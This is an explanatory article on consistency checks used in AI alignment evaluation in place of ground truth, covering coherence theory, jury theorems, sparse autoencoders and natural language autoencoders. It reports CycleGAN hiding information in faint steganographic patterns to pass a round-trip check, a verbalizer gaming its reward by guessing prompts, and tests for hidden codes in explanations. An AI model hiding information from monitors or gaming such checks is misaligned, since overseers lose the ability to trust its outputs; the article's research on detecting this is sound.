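# Consistency checks used in place of ground truth in AI alignment evaluation

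## What a consistency check can show

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. An alignment evaluation tests how far a system does so. In the simplest evaluations, an evaluator puts questions to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text), compares its answers with ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the model, and counts the errors.

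For many questions that matter for alignment, evaluators have no ground truth, so they often use a consistency check instead. They compare a system's outputs with each other, with another system's outputs, or with a reconstruction. Courts do something similar when they compare two witnesses' accounts of an event that no camera recorded.

### Why the answer key is missing

People cannot check the answers to some questions. Nobody can yet grade a forecast of next year's election, and few people can judge a long technical argument from a system more expert than they are.

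Other questions concern a model's hidden beliefs. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so an evaluator can't tell whether a model is lying from its statement alone, without knowing what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. There is therefore little to test an AI lie detector on. The paper examines several workarounds and concludes that they are valuable but insufficient alone.

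Ground truth can also be impractical to collect. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability, scores every new model configuration on 100 items across 29 languages. A bilingual person could supply the right answer to any one of these items, but not enough bilingual people are available often enough to keep pace with new configurations. Human graders' standards also shift over time, which would make this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

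### Four kinds of check

The checks in use differ in what they compare:

- A round-trip check converts something into another form and back, and scores how well the original returns. A sentence can go from English into Portuguese and back into English.
- Repeated sampling puts one question to one model many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary, and the evaluator records the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the same answer.
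- A comparison of several models puts one question to different models, or has several of them grade the same piece of work, and counts how many concur.
- A logical check tests a set of answers against a rule that every correct set must obey. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite, for instance, must add up to 100%.

Evaluators can run all of these checks on the text a model writes, and some of them on the model's internal workings. A neural network processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. No engineer decides what these numbers stand for, because they are set through training, so no key exists for reading them.

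Researchers often read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a probe as a freshly fitted linear decoder, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict the property. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples, so researchers who lack ground truth need a consistency rule that can stand in for the labels.

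Another tool is an autoencoder, which performs a round trip. One part turns the activation into a different form, and another part rebuilds the activation from that form alone. The usual score for the result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

In this formula, h is an original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average of the activations in the test set. Each activation is a list of numbers, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of h and ĥ. Σ adds these sums over the test set. If predicting the average every time leaves a total squared error of 200 and the reconstructions leave 50, the FVE is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. Perfect reconstructions score 1, and reconstructions no better than the average score 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the same definition in words,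 as the proportion of variation across a set of activations that the reconstructions capture. Some researchers instead measure the angle between an activation and its reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses such a score and sets its chance level by comparing reconstructions with mismatched activations.

Neither score has a term for whether the intermediate form is a correct description of the activation. Both measure only what comes back.

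### What a pass is worth

If a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, at least one of the figures is wrong. An evaluator can know this without waiting to see whether it rains, but the contradiction doesn't show where the error is.

Consistency alone does not show that a model's answers are accurate. If a check requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to sum to 100%, a model that meets this requirement passes whether it gives rain a 90% or a 10% chance. The philosopher Erik Olsson writes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) that a well-composed novel is usually untrue but may be more coherent than reality.

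A pass can still be evidence. How much evidence depends on how easily a wrong system would have passed too, and Bayes's theorem gives the exact relation:

posterior odds of being right = prior odds × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so even odds mean a 50% chance. The prior odds are the odds that a system is right before the check, and the posterior odds are the odds after it passes. P(pass | right) and P(pass | wrong) are the shares of right and wrong systems that pass.

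How much a pass shows depends on how many wrong systems also pass and how many systems were right to begin with. Suppose 50 of 100 systems are right, and every right system passes the check. If 10% of the wrong systems also pass, a system that passes has a 91% chance of being right (50 of 55). If 90% of the wrong systems pass, that chance falls to 53% (50 of 95), barely above the 50% before the check. If only 10 of the 100 systems are right, the chance is also 53% when 10% of the wrong systems pass (10 of 19).

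Correct systems sometimes fail a consistency check, which makes a failure less conclusive. This happens more often with round-trip checks than with checks based on logical rules, because the error may have occurred in the return step.

Evaluators most need to know P(pass | wrong), the probability that a wrong system or answer passes, but they cannot learn it from the consistency check itself. To estimate it, they need systems or answers that they know to be wrong. This requires ground truth for at least some cases, and a reason to think that errors on those cases resemble errors on the rest. The probability can also change when developers train a system to pass the check, because they reward every way of passing, including ways unrelated to being right.

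### When two judges agree

Two judges answer yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, so the odds that one judge's answer is right are 4 to 1. If the judges err independently, the other judge agrees 80% of the time when that answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 4, raising them to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the answer is right.

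Now suppose both judges repeat a shared source that is 80% accurate half of the time, and answer independently otherwise. The second judge then agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. Agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.5, from 4:1 to 6:1.

| How often the judges repeat a shared source | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
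|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
| Half of the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

Pairs of judges lower in the table agree more often, but their agreement is less valuable. An evaluator who saw only the middle column would rank the three pairs in the wrong order.

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the question has more wrong options. On a question with five options, two independent judges who are both wrong will often pick different wrong options. If their errors spread evenly over the four wrong options, two judges who are each right 80% of the time are right 98% of the time when they agree. Under the same assumption, even two judges who are each right only 30% of the time on ten-option questions are right 62% of the time when they agree.

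That gain depends on the judges' errors being spread across the wrong options. Suppose the same ten-option questions each contain one tempting wrong answer, and every judge who errs picks it. Two judges who are each right 30% of the time then agree mostly on the tempting answer, and their agreement lowers the chance that they are right from 30% to 16%.

### Lewis's witnesses and the coherence debate

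Philosophers studied this problem as a question about human knowledge. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may confirm little, but their agreement can make the story highly probable, because a false witness's story is "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices" (quoted in Olsson, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lewis compared it to drawing marbles from a very large lot and getting the single white one every time. However, he added that no amount of agreement can make the story credible unless each report has some credibility of its own.

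Laurence BonJour rejected that condition in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He was defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, without a foundation of beliefs that are secure on their own. He argued that Lewis's example of the witnesses shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" as long as the witnesses are independent.

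Lewis was right on the standard reading of independence, and the odds rule shows why. Suppose each witness's report that some claim A is true, taken alone, leaves the probability of A unchanged. Each witness is then as likely to report A when it is false as when it is true, so each ratio in the rule is 1. If the witnesses are independent once the truth or falsity of A is fixed, their ratios multiply, and the product is still 1. For example, two people guessing at random on ten-option questions are each right 10% of the time, and this rate is the same when their guesses coincide. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

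Huemer has since decided that his argument does not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he points out that a coherentist needs only a weaker condition: once one witness has asserted A, the other must be more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. In an artificial example, two witnesses toss one shared coin when A is true and separate coins when A is false, and each asserts A on heads and denies it on tails. A single report is no evidence about A, but from even odds two assertions raise the probability of A to two-thirds. Two denials raise it just as much, which is absurd as a model of testimony. Huemer noticed this consequence too, and avoids it by redefining what it means for a single report to carry no weight. This solution is logically sound, but it is hard to say why real witnesses would behave in the required way, as Huemer had already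 conceded in a 2006 review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*.

BonJour's argument relies on coherence over time, not only on agreement at one moment. As Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, BonJour argues that a system of beliefs probably matches reality if it stays coherent over the long run while observations that could upset it keep arriving, because the match is the best explanation of its stability. Hauptli objects that the input has to be real, not merely apparent. This objection matters for anyone borrowing the argument to support consistency checks, because they don't use real observational input.

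Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made a different objection in 1994, arguing that "coherence, per se, is not truth conducive" (quoted in Merricks 1995, *On Behalf of the Coherentist*). In their example, a detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, which removes the conflict and makes the beliefs fit together better. But the detective now believes one more thing that could be false, and a longer list of claims is less likely to be entirely true than the shorter list it extends.

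Luc Bovens and Olsson answered that this comparison leaves out the detective's evidence for the added belief that there was a twin. When one compares the probabilities given all the reports received, a larger and more coherent set can be more probable, and Bovens and Olsson constructed a case in which it is. Klein and Warfield had shown that adding detail makes a set of beliefs less probable on the same evidence, but not that coherence and truth are unconnected.

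The impossibility results that followed are harder to answer. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, grant the coherentist independent sources with some credibility each, and ask whether more coherent information is then more credible, other things being equal. They measure a source's reliability r by the ratio in the odds rule, turned upside down: x is P(report | false) divided by P(report | true), and r is 1 − x. For n claims from equally reliable sources, the probability that all the claims are true is

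a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

where a₀ is the probability, before any reports, that none of the claims is false, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims. Both start with a 0.05 probability of being true in full. The rest of the probability falls differently: 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 for one, two and three false claims in set S, against 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05 in set T. With sources of reliability 0.9, T is the more credible, at 0.65 against 0.61. With sources of reliability 0.5, S is ahead, at 0.17 against 0.15.

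Whichever of the two sets of claims a coherence measure ranks higher, that set will be the less credible one at some level of reliability. This is true of every coherence measure that uses only the probabilities of the claims.

Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) reaches a similar result with just two witnesses who say the same thing. In his model, the witnesses' reliability is unknown, and their agreement changes the estimate of it. For any measure that gives their matching statements different coherence scores under different probability assignments, he shows how to choose the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable so that the higher score goes with the lower chance that the statements are true.

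In a review, Huemer questions several of the assumptions behind this proof, the most relevant here being that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. Several separate witnesses who tell the same improbable story add a great deal of support for it, while one witness who repeats it several times adds almost none, even though the content is identical. Similarly, an evaluator with twenty matching answers cannot tell from the answers alone whether they amount to twenty witnesses or one. Bovens and Hartmann accept Huemer's point about sources and say that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source.

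Coherence still has some value. Olsson's encyclopedia entry reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. The entry also notes that incoherence remains a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Evaluators who distrust two judges often add more. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions. A group chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority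 is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time in a group of three and about 99% in a group of eleven.

Independence requires more than a lack of communication. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still err together because they all heard the same misleading testimony, share the same concepts, or sat in the same overheated courtroom. These common causes make their votes correlated. Language models trained on much the same text also have many common causes of error.

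Votes may well be independent within a group of cases that have the same common causes, but the theorem also needs jurors who are right more often than wrong. In some of these groups, the shared evidence misleads and each juror is wrong more often than right, so adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each of eleven jurors has a 20% chance of being right on misleading cases, the majority is wrong on 99% of them. *Jury Theorems* calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and gives it as the reason to reject the idea that very large groups are infallible. Averaging numerical scores has the same limit, since errors that all the scores share do not cancel out.

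### Two older round trips

Round-trip checks have another form of this problem, because the return step can reverse an error made in the outward step. People who cannot read the target language have long tested translation programs by translating a text out and back again, although specialists warn against it. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives an example from the online service Babelfish, which translated the English phrase "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", a meaningless phrase, and then translated that back into English as "tit for tat".

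Somers then tested how well round-trip scores predict outward scores. He used five free online systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back, and scored the outward and round-trip translations by how closely their wording matched a reference text. On BLEU, the standard measure of such overlap, the correlation between the two scores was −0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On another measure, the F-score, it was 0.61, which he considered far too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the system with the best outward translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

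This happened because those systems translated a sentence word for word when they could not analyse it, and a word-for-word translation is easy to reverse. Back-translation could therefore recover most of the original words even from the worst outward translations. In terms of the odds rule, P(pass | wrong) was high, and it was highest for the sentences that the systems handled worst. Somers cautions that both measures give high scores for matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, so human ratings of intelligibility might have changed his result.

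The failure was partly due to the translation systems of the time. Neural systems do not copy words through in this way, and round-trip scores do predict the quality of their translations, so the method has come back into use. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) proposes it for current multilingual models, and *M-GATE* uses it with two precautions that make it harder for a bad translation to pass. The model translates back in a separate request, without seeing the original, and the test sentences contain features that are often lost in translation. *M-GATE* acknowledges that its score still mixes the quality of the forward translation with that of the back-translation.

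Training produced the same weakness in the image network CycleGAN, whereas in translation it was an accident of design. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examines a version of the network with two converters that learned together. One converter, F, turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other, G, turned street maps into aerial photographs. Training pushed F's maps to look like real maps and G's photographs to look like real photographs. It also penalised any difference between an original image and its round-trip version, through the sum ‖GFx − x‖ + ‖FGy − y‖ for a photograph x and a map y. The designers hoped this penalty would force F to put the photograph's content into the visible content of the map.

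The reconstructed photographs were almost perfect, and they included details that the maps did not visibly show. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the reconstruction had every dot in place. A street map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees, so many different photographs fit the same map, and an ordinary street map could not have carried enough information to rebuild this one. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast in the apparently blank parts of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern. F had learned to store the missing detail in this pattern, and G had learned to read it.

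Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the map. Fine-grained noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too slight for a person to see, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any noise could. Smoother noise, which alters what a person would recognise as the map, had little effect. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. The researchers could also make G produce whatever photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to virtually any map. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on, so the round trip was making G more sensitive to such patterns.

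## Sparse autoencoders and the features they use to rebuild activations

A sparse autoencoder is an autoencoder whose intermediate form is a list of features. Researchers use it because the individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. A single number may be large in texts on several unrelated subjects. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. On this view, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the few concepts present in the text. These directions are the model's features.

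The autoencoder tries to recover them in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives a long list of feature strengths z₁, z₂, … zₘ, most of which are zero.
2. The decoder holds one direction dⱼ for each feature. It multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results, so that the reconstruction x̂ is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, plus a constant.
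3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the average loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ. The directions all have length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and reducing the strengths. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit. For instance, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

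In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Each autoencoder turned an activation of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 feature strengths, of which only about 80 to 320 were above zero.

Because of this sparsity, researchers took a high FVE as a sign that an autoencoder had found the model's own features. They reasoned that an autoencoder that can use only a few directions at a time should rebuild activations badly if its dictionary contains the wrong directions. In the odds rule, this means P(pass | wrong) should be low.

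### A perfect reconstruction from the wrong features

Suppose a model has a feature A for words that begin with L and a feature B for the word "lion". B never occurs without A. Their directions, a and b, are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. An autoencoder with room for two features could learn the true pair, or it could learn "A alone" and "A with B":

| Word | Activation | Penalty with directions a and b | Penalty with directions a and (a + b)/√2 |
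|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | a | 1 | 1 |
| "lion" | a + b | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations exactly, so both have an FVE of 1. The wrong dictionary has the lower loss because it uses only one active feature for "lion", while the true one uses two. The wrong dictionary's first feature has exactly the right direction and looks like a detector for words beginning with L, but it does not activate on "lion".

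*A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and proves a general version. In a range of autoencoders from no absorption to full absorption, all reconstruct perfectly, but the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, provided the narrower feature ever occurs. The paper also finds absorption in autoencoders trained on real language models. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post, reports experiments with artificial features that produced absorption even when the narrower feature sometimes occurred alone, depending on the strength of the penalty. When the relative strengths of the two features varied, the broad feature was sometimes weakly active instead of inactive.

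Under some conditions, rebuilding activations does identify the true features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features with sufficiently distinct directions, and that every combination of K features occurs. They prove that any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every activation from at most K features is the true dictionary in a different order. A smaller dictionary that rebuilds every activation must use at least 2K features for some of them.

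They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which now takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" would work better. This need doesn't arise in the lion example, because "lion" never occurs without L. No autoencoder can separate two features that always occur together.

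Peng and colleagues also found evidence that absorption can be temporary. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. As the autoencoders grew, the feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders more active features, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features had caused it.

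### Synthetic activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested the link between FVE and true features by making activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features. They compared the true and learned directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

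When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their fraction of variance explained (FVE) was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a similarity above 0.8.

The researchers then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as in real language. All four designs now reached an FVE of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%. An evaluator who saw only the FVE would have rated the four equally.

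Nearly all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. In this test, the most common 9% of features made up almost 60% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder could remove most of its error without learning the rest. This is a problem for alignment work because the feature an evaluator is looking for may be rare.

An FVE of 0.71 is modest, and real features, unlike these, are not independent of each other. Both objections are weaker for *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger synthetic benchmark with correlated, hierarchical features, on which Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs. A TopK autoencoder with an FVE of 0.90 had an average similarity to the true features of 0.64, while a BatchTopK autoencoder with an FVE of 0.89 had an average similarity of 0.49. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because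 a design that fails when activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model, where they may not be.

### Random directions and random networks

No list of true features exists for real language models, but researchers can build autoencoders that should fail. Korznikov and colleagues did this by keeping parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. In one version, the decoder's directions never changed. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

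On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.85, the soft-frozen version 0.79 and the fully frozen version 0.57. In a test of editing facts in the model, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. In a test of how well a single feature picks out a known concept, the fully frozen version scored 0.69 and the ordinary one 0.72.

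Trained autoencoders had a significantly higher FVE than the random versions in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on the other two tests, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the random versions match trained ones. The soft-frozen directions are also not entirely random, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. The experiment does show that these scores separate trained features from largely random ones by only a small margin, and an evaluator who sees a score of 0.79 without a baseline cannot tell which kind produced it.

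In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. These randomised models have learned nothing, so any learned concepts an autoencoder appears to find in them are spurious. In many settings, the reconstruction scores were close to those for the trained model. So were scores for how well a written description of a feature predicts where it is active, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the description scores fell to about chance.

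However, features in the trained model's later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may just pass on structure that the text already has. If so, the autoencoder describes the activations correctly, but its features are not evidence of anything the model learned.

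### Known concepts and unknown ones

Researchers can also test autoencoders against ground truth by using texts labelled for some concept. They train one probe on the autoencoder's feature strengths and another on the raw activations, then compare the probes' accuracy on new texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) did this across a large collection of datasets and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoder. If the features were the model's own units, one would expect them to make the labelled concepts easier to detect.

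*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that such tests measure the wrong thing. Before a probe can be trained, someone has to name the concept and label examples of it. An autoencoder produces candidate concepts that nobody had thought of, such as an unexpected property of the input that biases a model's decisions. The paper argues that the negative results involve known concepts, while the recent positive results involve unknown ones.

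This is a good defence of using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, because researchers can check each candidate on labelled data afterwards and lose only some time if it is wrong. It does not help researchers who hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. They would need to be confident that no feature is missing, but they cannot check candidates the autoencoder never produced.

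### Different seeds, different features

Two autoencoders can train on identical data but start from different random weights, set by a number called the seed. If both were finding the model's own features, their dictionaries should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two such autoencoders one to one to maximize total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

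Two TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features by this standard, and two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, an average of about 35% of each autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings, so any one training run misses some interpretable features.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with others trained on fewer. At 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well, but in one BatchTopK design only 2% of the features matched those learned from 500 million tokens, compared with 29% at 50 million.

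Later work makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. Removing unstable features barely affected reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders had apparently divided the same region in different ways.

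### Stability as a further consistency check

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should aim for features that are stable across random seeds and routinely report how stable they are. They measure stability by the average similarity of paired features, and reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M by choosing settings that maximised it. Common features were much more stable than rare ones, averaging 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the least frequent.

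Stability across seeds is also a consistency check, because it compares autoencoders only with each other. Song and colleagues therefore tested it on synthetic data, where it rose and fell with the recovery of true features. However, it could understate that recovery. When an autoencoder had room for 160 features and the data contained 80, similarity to the true features was 0.95, but similarity between seeds was only 0.77 because different runs learned different duplicates.

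Stability catches some errors that the other scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the written descriptions could still score well. When there is little real structure to find, an autoencoder learns different features each time it is trained.

Absorption is a different kind of error because it comes from the training data and the loss, which are the same for every seed. In the lion example, all the autoencoders could learn "A alone" and "A with B", and stability would be 1, the maximum. Comparing the learned directions with the true ones would hardly help, because the wrong dictionary has a similarity of 1 with A and 0.71 with B. Both features pass the usual threshold of 0.7, yet the detector for L still misses every lion. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained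 on different amounts of data converge on the same features if, among other conditions, only one set of features minimises the loss. That set need not match the features the model itself uses. Song and colleagues compared stability with the truth in synthetic tests, but these mostly drew the active features at random, so they provide little evidence about features that occur only with others.

Choosing by stability can also favour the wrong design. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in an older design with a sparsity penalty, against 52% for TopK with about the same number of active features. But in synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, where the true features are known, TopK came closer to them, at 0.97 against 0.63 for the older design. A researcher who chose by stability on GPT-2 would therefore have picked the design that did worse in the synthetic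 tests. The two studies used different data and measures, however, and Song and colleagues found TopK among the most stable designs on Pythia.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, recommends reporting how stable an autoencoder's features are and treating them as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may be as good. It also recommends interventions, such as deleting a feature to see whether the corresponding concept disappears from the model's responses. Unlike reconstruction scores, these tests measure effects on the model, but they too need random baselines, because the soft-frozen autoencoder did as well as the trained one at editing facts.

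## Natural language autoencoders and the round trip through words

Researchers must work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder stands for from the texts that activate it. A natural language autoencoder avoids this step because it represents activations in ordinary English. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone.

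The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, after using it in safety tests of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, explains that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic therefore uses a round trip, and counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation.

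### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the technical details. Both parts start as copies of the target model, which is the model whose activations the researchers want to understand. A round trip has three steps:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer and one token. They rescale h to length 1.
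2. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with h inserted where the prompt would normally contain a word. It writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads z and converts its own activation at the end of the prompt into an estimate, ĥ.

Training lowers the loss

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

where E is the average over activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer picks its words by random sampling, and regression cannot trace the error back through those choices, so it learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Each explanation earns the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes higher-scoring explanations more likely.

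Training from plain copies of the target model was unstable because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, without the activations, and had it describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on pairs of activations and descriptions, which gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

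Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires an explanation to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to what the activation contains. The loss therefore doesn't require the explanation to be true either. The readable English comes from the warm start and from a penalty on drifting from it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

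### Chalnev's independent version

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, describes a very similar design, developed independently on the open model Qwen3-8B. One test used the reconstructor to match each description to its source activation in a pool of 1,000. The nearest match was correct 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this as evidence that the round trip works, but sees little evidence in it that the descriptions are good.

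The descriptions often had the right structure but the wrong details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. For multiplications with two-digit answers, a probe could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time, but none of 50 descriptions gave the correct answer. A probe classified a text's sentiment correctly in 88.5% of cases, compared with 72.5% for a judge model that read the description.

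Chalnev traces these failures to the reward. The reconstructor is a modified copy of the target model, so any text that resembles the original prompt will put it in a similar state. This rewards the verbalizer for guessing the prompt, whether or not its text describes what the activation means. The verbalizer can also add its own reasoning. If it infers that the prompt was a sum, it may solve the sum while writing, so a reader cannot tell whether the activation contained the answer.

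### Evidence that the explanations are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders for three Claude models in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation contains. Scores generally improved as the FVE rose, although some gains were small. On one set of classification tasks, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests show that the explanations carry information about the input, but not that they reveal hidden reasoning.

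The researchers also looked for hidden codes like those CycleGAN developed in its maps. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but a code could also be in the claims themselves. If a verbalizer always wrote about kings when the text was about football, the French version would still mention kings, and the reconstructor could still decode it.

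Other tests edited the explanations to see whether the target model's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, edited related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the original activation. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time and sometimes produced garbled lines.

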